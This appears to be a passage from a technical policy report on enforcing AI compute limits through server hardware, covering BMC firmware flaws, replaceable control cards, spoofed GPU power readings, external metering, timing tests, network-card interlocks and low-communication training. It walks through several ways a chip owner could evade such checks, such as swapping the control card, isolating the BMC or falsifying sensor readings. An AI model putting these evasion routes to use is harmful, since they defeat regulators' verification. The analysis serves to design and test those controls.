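- In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added another MegaRAC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. A member of the firmware security company Eclypsium believed it was the first BMC flaw on the list. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* names NVIDIA, AMD and Supermicro among the companies that use MegaRAC.
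- In September 2025, NVIDIA released fixes for the BMCs in its DGX servers and for the management controllers on its HGX baseboards, according to NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025). Enforcing a limit on the baseboard therefore wouldn't avoid the need for patches.
- In August 2026, Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, reported 123 confirmed findings from a study that collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. AI models did much of the analysis. His company, runZero, lists OpenBMC among the affected firmware, along with products from Dell, HPE and Supermicro.

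Moore's project used 38 billion tokens in a month, a modest expense for anyone who owns a GPU cluster. Vendors can use the same methods to find and fix flaws first, but the fixes help a regulator only if the owner installs them. An owner who wants to be able to exploit a flaw has a reason to stay on the old firmware version. So a regulator would need to set a minimum version and find out which version each BMC is running.

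Moore also describes a weakness that OpenBMC has by design. Software with full control of the host can use an internal connection to get administrator rights over the BMC without a password, unless someone has turned on an optional filter. This helps an owner who has forgotten a password, but a BMC meant to police the host's owner would have to close the connection or restrict it to harmless commands.

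### Replacing the whole controller

If the BMC is on a plug-in DC-SCM card, the owner may not need to defeat its firmware, because the standard is designed to make the card separable. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) explains that moving management and security off the motherboard lets companies develop them independently of the server's architecture and use the same firmware on different models.

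Open Compute Project's *Project Argus* (2023) specifies the card that Cloudflare designed with Lenovo. A connector and two small screws hold it in place. Besides the BMC, it carries the hardware root of trust, the TPM and the memory that stores the host's start-up firmware. Removing the card therefore removes all the checks described above. The connector has a signal that indicates an opened chassis, but the signal goes to the card, so any log the card kept of the intrusion would be removed with it.

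Replacement cards are easy to obtain. Flex (2025) sells cards with an AST2600 and a separate root-of-trust chip, and Antmicro (2025) has released a fully open-source reference design for a card that meets version 2.1 of the standard. The connector's layout is public. A replacement card would still need start-up firmware that suits the particular motherboard and the right signals to turn it on. Any competent server maker can meet these electrical and practical requirements.

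A manufacturer could design a motherboard that supplies power only after receiving a signature from the card. This would tie the card to the motherboard, but the owner could still move the GPU baseboard to another server. It would also slow legitimate repairs, because someone would have to authorize each new card. Soldering the BMC to the motherboard would make replacement harder but not impossible, since the Chinese repair firms do comparable work every day.

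Making replacement detectable is easier. Each root of trust has a secret key that a substitute lacks, so an inspector who keeps a register of keys can notice when reports signed with the old key stop. Data centers routinely replace failed cards, so the register would need a procedure for these replacements, such as requiring the owner to return the old card. Otherwise an owner could declare a working card broken and run it elsewhere, where it would send reports as if it were still in its original server.

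### Cutting the controller off

An owner can also leave a genuine BMC with approved firmware in place but block it from communicating with anyone outside. The BMC then can't send reports to an inspector or receive new rules.

This is hard to treat as suspicious because security experts recommend much the same thing. After its study, NVIDIA advised putting BMCs on isolated management networks and never exposing them to the internet. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) gives the same advice and notes that GPU clusters can have thousands of servers on shared management networks, so one compromised BMC might let an attacker reach others. US agencies published guidance on hardening BMCs in June 2023. Many owners have ignored such warnings. Moore's scan of the public internet found 83,659 BMCs, and 24,129 of the devices it reached would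 give a stranger information for guessing a password.

The owner usually controls every network path out of the BMC. Some BMCs have their own network port, and others share one with the host. On some servers an administrator can switch between the two. In the GB200 switch tray, the BMC's attestation reports can leave through a dedicated management port or through the switch's own software, and NVIDIA requires a login for either. So an outside inspector would need both a network connection and an account from the owner.

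A BMC can stay on an isolated network, as good practice recommends, and still report to an outside inspector. The inspector can send a fresh challenge to the owner, who passes it to the BMC and sends back the signed answer. The owner can read the messages to check that they contain no secrets but can't alter them without invalidating the signature. At a site with no outside connection, someone could carry the messages on a storage device.

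If a BMC only has to report violations, its silence looks the same as compliance. A missed-report rule instead treats silence as a violation that the owner must explain. This rule can catch both isolation and replacement without any change to the GPU, but it only produces notice, the weakest form of binding.

The rule also has to tolerate ordinary faults. If an inspector expects a daily report from each of 10,000 servers, and faults stop one report in 1,000, there will be ten false alarms a day. If the inspector instead waits until a server misses three days in a row, and the faults are independent, the chance of three misses falls to one in a billion for each server, and false alarms almost disappear. In practice a broken BMC stays broken until someone repairs it, so false alarms would be more common than that. Waiting would also give an owner who cut off a BMC on purpose three days before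 anyone asked about it.

The BMC could go further by holding a lease and switching the server off if no signed renewal arrived. Isolating the BMC would then stop the GPUs. The GPUs would need no new circuits, because the BMC already controls the server's power. Renewals could travel by the same indirect route as the reports, so the management network could stay closed to the internet.

The BMC would need a clock that the owner can't set back. Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among their design goals, but a BMC that gets the time from the owner's network wouldn't meet that goal. The length of the lease also matters, because a 30-day lease would let an isolated server run for up to a month, while a one-day lease could shut down an honest operator's data center after a long network failure.

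A lease held by the BMC works only while the genuine BMC controls the power. An owner facing a shutdown would have a stronger reason to replace the card, and preventing that would require the GPU to check the lease itself. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which an accelerator's firmware needs periodic licenses, which the regulator issues only after auditors have received evidence of compliance. An isolated BMC could not supply that evidence, so its GPUs would eventually stop.

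Without such a check in the GPU, a missed-report rule is probably the more useful of the two for owners with something to lose, such as a cloud company that wants to keep buying chips. It does not cover smuggled servers that no inspector has registered. A BMC that reports on time can also be wrong about the GPU, because it depends on other parts for its readings.

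## Can an off-die controller believe what it is told about the GPU?

An off-die controller can check a GPU's identity and firmware fairly well, but it has much less reason to trust readings of what the GPU is doing. The readings pass through several other parts on the way to the BMC, and industry specifications allow them to be sent unsigned. An inspector can compare them with power and heat measurements taken outside the GPU, or send the GPU test work and time the answers. An owner might defeat any one of these checks, but defeating several at once would be much harder.

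### From the sensor to the inspector

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several NVIDIA cards apart and found small resistors in the path of the incoming current. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across each resistor, which is proportional to the current. The card's electronics and firmware then convert the result to watts and average it to produce the power reading.

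The number then travels over the sideband. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a draft specification by Blocker, Bodner and other engineers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, describes the route. The wiring is usually I2C, a slow two-wire connection, or its successor I3C. A protocol called MCTP gives each part an address and carries messages between parts. A message can hold a reading in a standard format called PLDM or in one defined by the vendor. The draft calls for power and temperature readings once a second.

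On a baseboard with several GPUs, the readings first reach the board's own management controller. DMTF, the industry body that publishes the SPDM standard, shows this controller between the GPUs and the server's BMC in its *GPU Profile Use Cases*. Single cards can have one too. AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* describes a "satellite controller" on Alveo cards that communicates with the BMC. The BMC then publishes the readings through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers.

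OpenBMC's *nvidia-gpu*, a code change by an NVIDIA engineer, shows part of this route on a GB200 system. In the engineer's test, the BMC requested a GPU's temperature in a vendor-defined message, received about 36°C and published it. OpenBMC also has commands for reading a GPU's power draw, energy use and voltage. The test output lists the stored temperature as writable, so software with enough privileges on the BMC could presumably replace the value before anyone outside saw it.

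| Stage | What happens to the reading | What authentication covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A voltage represents the current or temperature | Nothing, because an analog signal can't carry a signature |
| GPU firmware | It converts and averages the signal | The firmware's identity, but not the reading |
| Sideband | A message carries the number | The message, but only if the devices have set up a secure session |
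| Baseboard controller | It collects readings from several GPUs | The controller's firmware, if it supports attestation |
| BMC | It stores and publishes the number | The BMC's firmware, if it supports attestation |
| Remote report | The BMC sends the number to an inspector | Which BMC sent it, if the BMC signs the report |

The BMC is probably the easiest place to falsify a reading, because an owner who can alter its software can copy the change to every server. Falsifying the sideband would mean adding or replacing electronics in each machine, which a good repair firm could do. Altering the GPU's firmware would require defeating its secure boot or exploiting a flaw.

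Falsifying the sensor's reading takes physical work on every GPU. Yang and colleagues mention that overclockers already tamper with the resistors to make their cards exceed the normal power limit. An owner who did this to hide something would risk damaging the GPU, because it uses the same reading to limit its own power, and a false reading can remove that protection against overload.

Even genuine readings can be inaccurate. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the error in reported power was usually within 5%, rather than the 5 watts NVIDIA stated. For an H100 at 700 watts, 5% is 35 watts. The A100 and H100 also sampled their power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, and one A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts for repeated runs of the same program. Averaging over a long job removes much of the sampling error, but it doesn't remove a fixed error in the resistor.

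Any method that relies on the GPU's own readings has these weaknesses. For example, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that looks for AI training in such readings. The paper draws on 152 workloads, including 59 training jobs disguised as something else. The classifier might detect a disguised job, but it is unlikely to work if the readings themselves are falsified, so the paper relies on other hardware mechanisms to deliver the data securely.

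Petrie and Aarne warn that readings from the BMC's plug-in card may be easier to spoof because the card is not on the main data path. An owner can change a reading on this sideband without corrupting the data that the GPU needs for its job. They say a sophisticated owner might even spoof direct reads of the GPU's memory over PCIe, since these pass through several components. They suggest using several independent sources so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them.

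### What an authenticated session adds

Ordinary SPDM attestation identifies a GPU and its firmware, but it doesn't protect the power readings that follow. To protect those, the BMC and GPU need an SPDM session, in which they agree on temporary keys for securing later messages. The BMC can then tell that a reading came from the GPU it authenticated and that nobody changed it on the way.

The industry's minimum requirements don't include sessions. Blocker and colleagues require an accelerator to provide certificates, answer challenges and sign fresh measurements of its firmware, but their list has no command for setting up a session. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, recommends the session commands without requiring them. NVIDIA (2025) lists no session commands among the SPDM commands its network devices support. A GPU can therefore meet the draft specification and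 still send its power readings unprotected. Requiring sessions seems a fairly modest change, since the standard already defines them.

A session protects data only between its two endpoints. If it runs from the GPU to the baseboard controller, the BMC still has to trust the baseboard controller, and the inspector has to trust both. The GPU could instead sign its readings for the inspector directly, so that the BMC would only relay them.

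Neither arrangement ensures that the sensor's reading is accurate. If someone has altered the resistor, the GPU will sign the wrong number, and the signature will still be valid.

A session also can't show that the list of GPUs is complete. The BMC discovers GPUs by looking for devices on the management wiring and giving them addresses. A GPU that isn't connected to this wiring never appears on the list, and the V100 adapter described earlier worked without that connection. Eight valid sessions prove that the BMC is communicating with eight genuine GPUs, but the server could contain another GPU that the BMC can't detect.

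### Measuring power and heat outside the GPU

A separate power sensor can measure a GPU's power use without relying on the GPU's firmware. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes such sensors in HPE Cray supercomputers, where they measure the electricity entering each accelerator before the last voltage conversion. In product tests, these readings were accurate to within 5% on one model and 1% on another. They are consistently a little higher than the accelerator's own readings because they include conversion losses. An inspector could record the normal gap and investigate if it changed.

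Many servers have a coarser version of this check. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) read a whole server's power from its BMC once a second, then subtracted the power of the GPUs, host processors and memory. The remainder includes fans, drives and losses in the power supplies. If a GPU reported too little power, the remainder would grow for no apparent reason. But the BMC provides the total, so altered BMC software could hide the discrepancy unless the inspector had a separate meter.

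External meters are more accurate, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that they don't scale easily to large clusters. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a few standard meters might cover a whole data center, while precise readings for each chip may require redesigned servers with thousands of small sensors. Metering more equipment together is cheaper, but the inspector then has to estimate and subtract the power of everything that isn't a GPU.

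A fast enough sensor can also help identify the kind of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other programs, at ten million samples a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The moment when the GPU updates the model's parameters made training particularly recognizable. The useful signal was mostly below 20,000 cycles a second, so a much slower sensor might be enough, but it would still have to be thousands of times as fast as a BMC that takes one reading a second.

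The 97% figure is for workloads that nobody had tried to disguise. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that a country could disguise how heavily its chips were being used by making training perhaps 20% less efficient. They expected similar problems with power draw. They suggested giving inspectors temporary access to the code so that they could record what the approved workloads look like on the owner's own machines. Later readings would have to stay close to those records, which would make it much harder for the owner to disguise a workload.

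Even an accurate power reading isn't enough to determine how much computation a GPU has done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the number of operations as power multiplied by operations per watt, added up over time. Operations per watt depend on the type of arithmetic, memory use, clock speed and temperature, so the same amount of energy could be used for different amounts of computation.

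The main physical way around a power meter is to supply electricity by another route, such as a hidden cable or an unmetered generator. Measuring heat is a useful cross-check because nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, however it was supplied. In a liquid-cooled server, heat output is the coolant's flow rate multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. Ten liters of water a minute, warming by 10°C, carry away about 7 kilowatts. An error of 1°C in the temperature rise would change that figure by 10%, so heat measurements are better at revealing a hidden rack than a single hidden GPU.

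### Testing the GPU with work

An inspector can also give the GPU a task and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studied how much this could reveal if neither the GPU nor its host were trustworthy. They designed four tests. Three measure how busy the GPU's processing circuits are, because a GPU that is already working takes longer to answer:

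- A hash puzzle, similar to those in cryptocurrency mining, requires many guesses in parallel. On a T4, a small data-center GPU, solutions took longer while a language model was running, and longer still with a larger model.
- A delay function requires a long series of steps in a fixed order. Its timing was much more predictable than the hash puzzle's.
- A matrix puzzle uses the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. On an H100, it slowed in proportion to the size of the model running beside it.

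Solution times for the hash and matrix puzzles vary widely, since the GPU may find an answer early or late. The times follow an exponential distribution, so the standard error of their average is the average divided by the square root of the number of puzzles. An inspector would therefore need to time about 900 puzzles for a 10% slowdown to equal three standard errors. Running puzzles continuously also raised power use and noticeably slowed legitimate work.

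The fourth test checks memory. The inspector fills part of the GPU's memory with random data, then sends challenges at unpredictable times, on average once a minute in the study. To answer, the GPU has to read that data in a scattered order. If the owner has moved the data out to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. Monfared and colleagues ran 550 tests with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than when it was in the GPU's, which made the two cases easy to distinguish. When a 72-billion-parameter model ran on the same GPU, some of the data no longer fitted, and the answer was visibly late.

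This test used almost no extra power, but it occupied three quarters of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Losing that much memory would seriously constrain a busy GPU but hardly affect an idle one, so the test is best suited to checking claims that a GPU is idle. It could still miss a model that fits in the remaining 20 gigabytes, such as one with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. A GPU could also retrieve data from a neighboring GPU over NVLink faster than from the host, so an inspector should test all the GPUs in a server at once.

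Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work. The tests also don't identify an individual GPU. The study's numerical fingerprint distinguishes one GPU model from another, but a spare GPU of the same model could respond instead. The owner would have to keep that spare free, which makes cheating more expensive but still possible.

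### A server that reports low power

Suppose a server with eight H100s reports a steady 100 watts for each GPU, as if all were idle, but some may actually be working at 600 watts. Suppose also that the rest of the server draws 2 kilowatts, give or take 0.4 because of fans and host processors. If the reports were true, the whole server would draw between 2.4 and 3.2 kilowatts. Each GPU running at 600 watts would add 0.5 kilowatts to that.

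A server meter with a 5% error could show as much as 3.36 kilowatts for an honest server and as little as 3.23 for one with two GPUs secretly working, so the inspector couldn't tell which it was. With three GPUs secretly working, it would show at least 3.7 kilowatts, more than it could show for an honest server. A meter with a 1% error would reliably detect two GPUs but not one. Even a perfect meter could miss one, because the uncertainty about how much power the fans and host processors use is larger than the power of a single GPU.

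A rack meter is less sensitive. If the rack also holds three servers doing declared work at 8 kilowatts each, again give or take 0.4, a meter with a 1% error would barely detect it if all eight GPUs were working, and one with a 5% error might miss it. A separate sensor at each GPU would work much better, because it would read at most 105 watts for an idle GPU and at least 570 for a working one.

The table lists a check as catching a false report only if even the worst combination of these errors could not hide it. The entries for the memory test are less certain because nobody has measured its error rates. Every entry in the table assumes that the owner hasn't tampered with the meters.

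| What is really happening | Rack meter, 1% error | Server meter, 5% error | Sensor at each GPU, 5% error | Memory test on all eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight GPUs are working | Barely catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches work that needs more than about 20 GB per GPU |
| One GPU is working | May miss it | May miss it | Catches it | Catches work that needs more than about 20 GB |
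| The GPUs are in another building | May miss it | May miss it | Catches it | Catches it unless enough GPUs of the same model are free to answer |
| A ninth GPU is working on separate power | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

If sensors at each GPU are too expensive, an inspector could combine a server meter with a matrix puzzle sent to all eight GPUs at a random moment. If the puzzle brings each GPU to 600 watts, it should raise an idle server's power by about 4 kilowatts. Power would rise little if the GPUs were already working, whether the owner kept the hidden job running or paused it to answer. If the GPUs were in another building, the rise would happen there and the server's meter would miss it.

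One secretly working GPU would reduce the rise from 4 kilowatts to 3.5, a difference of 0.5 kilowatts, while a 5% error on 4 kilowatts is only 0.2 kilowatts. The combination is more sensitive than the meter alone because it compares the server's power draw with its draw a few seconds earlier, so the unknown power of the fans and host processors mostly cancels out. The test would have to be short enough that the fans didn't speed up. An owner could try to imitate the rise with other equipment that draws power on cue. The method would need trials on real servers before anyone relied on it.

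None of these checks would find the ninth GPU if it had its own power cable and no management connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends inspections for hidden cables and generators, and checks on cooling and heat. A hidden GPU that worked with other machines would also need a network connection, which an inspector could look for.

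## Can network cards and switches limit how many GPUs work together?

Network cards and switches can limit how many GPUs work together on a particular network, and they are better placed to do this than the BMC. But they can't stop an owner from connecting the same GPUs with other equipment. Newer training methods also need far less communication, so a limit that would once have severely slowed a large training run may now have little effect.

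### Why large training runs need the network

Training a large model takes more memory and computing power than one GPU has, so engineers divide the work among many. Across servers they often use data parallelism, in which each group of GPUs holds its own copy of the model and learns from different examples. In each step, the groups exchange and average their gradients, the changes their examples suggest for the model's parameters, so that the copies stay identical. *Agora* (2026) notes that without careful design these exchanges can take longer than the computation, and that no step can finish until every participant has finished.

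This dependence makes a limit enforced through the network harder to evade than one enforced through the BMC. Falsifying the BMC's power readings or cutting it off would not harm the job or slow it down. But falsifying the gradients that pass through a NIC would damage the model, and a server without a working network connection drops out of the run.

### Links inside a server or rack

A limit in the network restricts only the number of servers in a job, because GPUs in one server can work together over NVLink without a network card. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) describes eight GPUs per server as an industry convention, which AMD, Intel and Huawei also follow.

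In rack-scale systems the group is much larger. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rents out NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks as UltraServers. AWS's *Use P6e-GB200 UltraServers with Amazon EKS* explains that AWS's own network carries traffic between these racks, while traffic between GPUs in the same rack can stay on NVLink. *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) lists 360 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for the 72 GPUs, about as many as 180 H100s.

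A few such racks can train a large model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run by Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford. The model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports a plan to use 11 GB200 NVL72 racks for about three months and perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, one rack could finish the work in a little under three years. A rule that kept racks from communicating would greatly slow such a project but not prevent it.

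A limit within a rack would have to act on NVLink, for example in the NVLink switches. These switches would be much harder to replace than ordinary network switches because NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology. But NVIDIA would have to build the limit, and it would only divide a group of 72 GPUs into smaller groups.

### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne propose a stronger version of flexHEG in which the guarantee processor sits on the GPU's main data path. They call this part an interlock. If all data and instructions have to pass through it, it can observe and block them without anyone having to trust or understand the GPU's internal workings.

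An interlock could be on the die, beside it, in the memory or in a separate network part. An interlock closer to the die can access more data but must handle it faster. An H100 exchanges data fastest with its memory, more slowly over NVLink and most slowly over PCIe, which leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favor the network card (NIC) partly because it handles the lowest of these rates, and partly because companies other than the GPU's maker might be able to build it.

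To control which GPUs can work together, the interlocks encrypt what they send. Petrie and Aarne call the process encrypted cluster formation:

1. The operator declares a graph of the planned cluster. It gives every device a unique identifier and lists which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices to which it will need to send data.
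3. It obtains those devices' public keys. In one version it asks an outside authority, which returns the keys with a signed approval and can set limits on time or bandwidth. In the other it looks them up in a local table, with no outside approval.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key for each approved recipient and sends the copies out.
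6. The recipients decrypt the session key. They can also check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data, and the job can begin.

A device outside the approved group can still receive the traffic but can't read it without the session key. The authority could therefore cap the size of a cluster by rejecting any graph with too many devices. The version with a local table doesn't need the authority's cooperation for each job, so the guarantee processors must enforce the cap themselves.

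Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many devices. An attacker who compromises one device therefore gets the session key of every device that sends to it, and could read their traffic or forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their recent traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries but not prevent eavesdropping. Some network switches add up gradients in transit to save time. These switches would need their own guarantee processors, since they can't add encrypted numbers.

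### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation this encryption needs and compare it with the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. They assume that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations.

| Data to encrypt | Gigabytes a second | Operations a second | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe traffic | 128 | 0.96 × 10¹³ | 0.5% |
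| NVLink traffic | 900 | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3% |
| Memory traffic | 3,000 | 22.5 × 10¹³ | 11% |

The printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory's 3,000 gigabytes a second, but the 0.5% result is correct for PCIe's 128 gigabytes a second. All the figures in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates. The H100's rated capacity is for matrix multiplication, which is very different from encryption, so the percentages are a better guide to the extra circuitry and energy than to how much a GPU would slow down.

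The cost of putting a limit in the NIC looks manageable, because modern NICs already contain encryption hardware and can handle up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. Changing a large operator's network would probably cost more, because the big cloud companies have their own hardware and procedures for managing and encrypting their networks.

### BlueField Astra

NVIDIA already sells something close to a network interlock, though for a different purpose. BlueField Astra, a feature of the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts all of a compute node's network traffic under the control of a DPU. An AI cluster usually has a front-end network, which connects it to users and storage, and a back-end network, which connects its servers to each other for training. Cloud companies already used DPUs to control the front end. NVIDIA says Astra extends that control to the back end by connecting the DPU directly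 to the SuperNICs, the cards that carry the training traffic. The cloud company sends its rules to the DPU through a separate management port, and the SuperNICs enforce them in hardware.

Astra is for "bare-metal" rental, in which a customer gets a whole machine and controls its operating system. Normally, such a customer could reconfigure the network cards. With Astra, the customer's software can send data through the network cards (SuperNICs) but can't see or change their settings.

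Astra therefore protects the cloud provider from its tenants, but a regulator would still have to trust the provider, which owns the hardware and sets the rules. A government that did trust its cloud companies could, for example, require them to cap the number of servers that an unidentified customer can connect. The customer could not get around the cap by altering the hardware, having no physical access to it. The customer might rent a second group of servers from another company, so the companies would have to compare their customers.

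If the owner is the adversary, Astra has the same weakness as the BMC. A regulator would have to control the DPU's firmware and rules, and the owner would have a reason to replace the DPU or the SuperNICs. NVIDIA does not describe any check that would prevent the GPUs from working with substitutes.

### Other cards, switches and cables

Cloud companies have already shown that the NIC can be replaced. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* says that its Nitro System handles networking, storage and other input and output on its servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. AWS gives its NVL72 racks 28.8 terabits per second through its own network adapters, or 400 gigabits per second for each GPU, so the replacement is not slow. Petrie and Aarne cite this replacement as a reason to put flexHEG in the NIC, since a regulator's card could fit where Amazon's does. But an owner could also use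 that slot for a card with no limits.

AWS has the money and engineers to design its own cards, and presumably some cooperation from NVIDIA. A smaller owner could buy fast network cards from another manufacturer, but might have trouble getting them to work well in a rack designed for NVIDIA's.

Switches are even easier to do without. NVIDIA's *Combined memory and compute over a direct high-speed link* explains how to connect two machines with two cables and no switch, at 400 gigabits a second per cable. Direct cables become impractical for large clusters, but an owner could buy switches that don't enforce the limit.

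A training job can also run without the fast network. NVIDIA's *Attaching a Training Workload to the Cluster Fabric* warns customers that if they forget to connect a job to that network, the software falls back to the server's primary network connection. The job still finishes without an error, but far more slowly. NVIDIA designed its software to fail open in this way, which is sensible for customers but means that blocking only the fast network would slow a job rather than stop it.

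Switch limits and NIC limits fail in different ways. The table assumes that the NICs encrypt their traffic and communicate only with approved peers.

| What the owner does | Limit in the switches | Limit in the NICs |
|---|---|---|
| Installs other switches | Fails | Holds |
| Connects servers directly | Fails | Holds |
| Replaces the NICs | Holds | Fails |
| Adds a second NIC to each server | Holds only if the new cards use the same switches | Fails |
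| Replaces both switches and NICs | Fails | Fails |

A NIC-based limit is stronger than a switch-based one because it doesn't depend on the equipment between the servers. Its weakness is that data can reach the GPU by other paths. For instance, Petrie and Aarne note that NVL72 trays have eight PCIe slots for drives, some of which may be empty. They mention the slots as a possible place for a guarantee processor, but an owner might be able to use them for another network connection. Blocking such paths would require a physical enclosure around the GPU and its NIC, or a GPU that rejects unapproved cards.

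### How much network a training run needs

Suppose 20 servers with eight B200 GPUs each are training a 70-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 140 gigabytes. With the usual method of combining them, each server sends 1.9 times that amount, or 266 gigabytes, every time the servers synchronize.

insideHPC's *AWS Announces AI Servers with NVIDIA Blackwell* (2025) lists up to 3.2 terabits a second of networking for such a server, equal to eight connections of 400 gigabits. At that speed, sending 266 gigabytes takes 0.7 seconds. Over a single 100-gigabit connection, it takes 21 seconds.

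How much this matters depends on how long the servers compute between exchanges. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of almost the same size on similar servers, and each step took about 40 seconds. The 100-gigabit connection would therefore make the run about 1.5 times as long, which is inconvenient but would not prevent it.

Slower connections would delay a larger cluster more. If 1,000 servers shared the same number of examples per step, each would compute for only 0.8 seconds before synchronizing. The run would then take about 15 times as long on 100-gigabit connections as on the fast network.

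In low-communication training, the servers synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each group of servers trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then average the total changes to their copies, apply the average and continue training. Covenant-72B was trained with a related method, with 30 steps between exchanges. Each server sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes, rounded to two bits each, and kept a running record of what it had left out to add to later updates.

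Together, the selection and rounding shrink each update by a factor of 146 compared with sending every change at four bytes. For a 70-billion-parameter model, an update is about 1.9 gigabytes. Each server must download the updates from the other 19, or 36 gigabytes in all.

| Connection per server | When the servers synchronize | Time per exchange | Length of the run, relative to no communication |
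|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 Gb/s | Every step | 0.7 seconds | 1.02 |
| 100 Gb/s | Every step | 21 seconds | 1.5 |
| 100 Gb/s | Every 30 steps | 21 seconds | 1.02 |
| 1 Gb/s | Every step | 35 minutes | 54 |
| 1 Gb/s | Every 30 steps, with compression | 5 minutes | 1.2 |

Like the earlier NVLink estimates, these figures assume rated speeds and no overlap between computing and communicating. They also cover only the time per step, and infrequent synchronization can make each step less useful. Still, they show that a regulator who cut the connection to 1 gigabit a second would make ordinary training impractically slow but would take only about a fifth of the speed from the low-communication version.

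Covenant-72B is evidence that this works in practice. Its participants computed for about 20 minutes at a time and then communicated for about 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of their time computing. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method, reports the same 70 seconds in a test with 20 participants. It gives a top download speed of 500 megabits a second, which looks too low, because moving 36 gigabytes in 70 seconds takes about 4 gigabits a second. Even 4 gigabits a second is less than 1/700 of the bandwidth AWS offers for an eight-GPU server.

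The participants in Covenant-72B also never connected to each other directly. Each uploaded its updates to ordinary cloud storage, and the others downloaded them from there. A rule about which GPUs may communicate would not prevent this unless it also covered storage, which a training cluster needs to load data and save its model.

### The limits of low-communication training

A defender of network limits could reply that these methods produce worse models, or haven't been tried at the scale that matters. Some evidence supports both points. Covenant-72B scored below Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, on five of seven benchmarks, though it trained on only about half as much text. Its training run took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of the total planned for Marin's run. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a framework for models of more than 100 billion parameters, but Lidin and colleagues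 described the Covenant-72B run as the largest of its kind.

Results on model quality are mixed but have improved. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) pointed out that most studies had compared how well models predict text, but not how they perform on tasks after fine-tuning. In its own small test, DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google researchers, later reported that its version matched ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and that the models did about as well after fine-tuning. In one simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, keeping the hardware busy 90% of the time required 104 gigabits a second of bandwidth with ordinary training, 1.7 with Decoupled DiLoCo, and 0.43 when compression was added.

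The Google team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips spread across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the chips in one place, while ordinary training over the same connections was more than 10 times slower. The team calls that comparison somewhat contrived, since nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for it. Quality fell slightly when the researchers divided a 2-billion-parameter run among 16 groups instead of eight, so dividing a cluster into many small groups still has a drawback.

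Memory is a firmer constraint, because in these methods each group normally holds a full copy of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so eight H100s have room for about 40 billion parameters, eight B200s for almost 90 billion, and a GB200 NVL72 for over 800 billion. An owner can move some of the data to the host's memory or divide a model between groups, but both slow training. A limit on group size could still restrict model size if the groups were single servers, but it would do little if they were whole racks.

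Scher and Thiergart considered capping the bandwidth between groups of GPUs ("pods") so tightly that communication would take more than 99% of a job's time. They recognized that low-communication methods weaken such a cap. If a job needs one day of computing and 99 of communicating, reducing the traffic a hundredfold shortens it from 100 days to about two. Rahman (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026) judges bandwidth caps largely ineffective and recommends tracking chips and setting thresholds for both computing power and memory.

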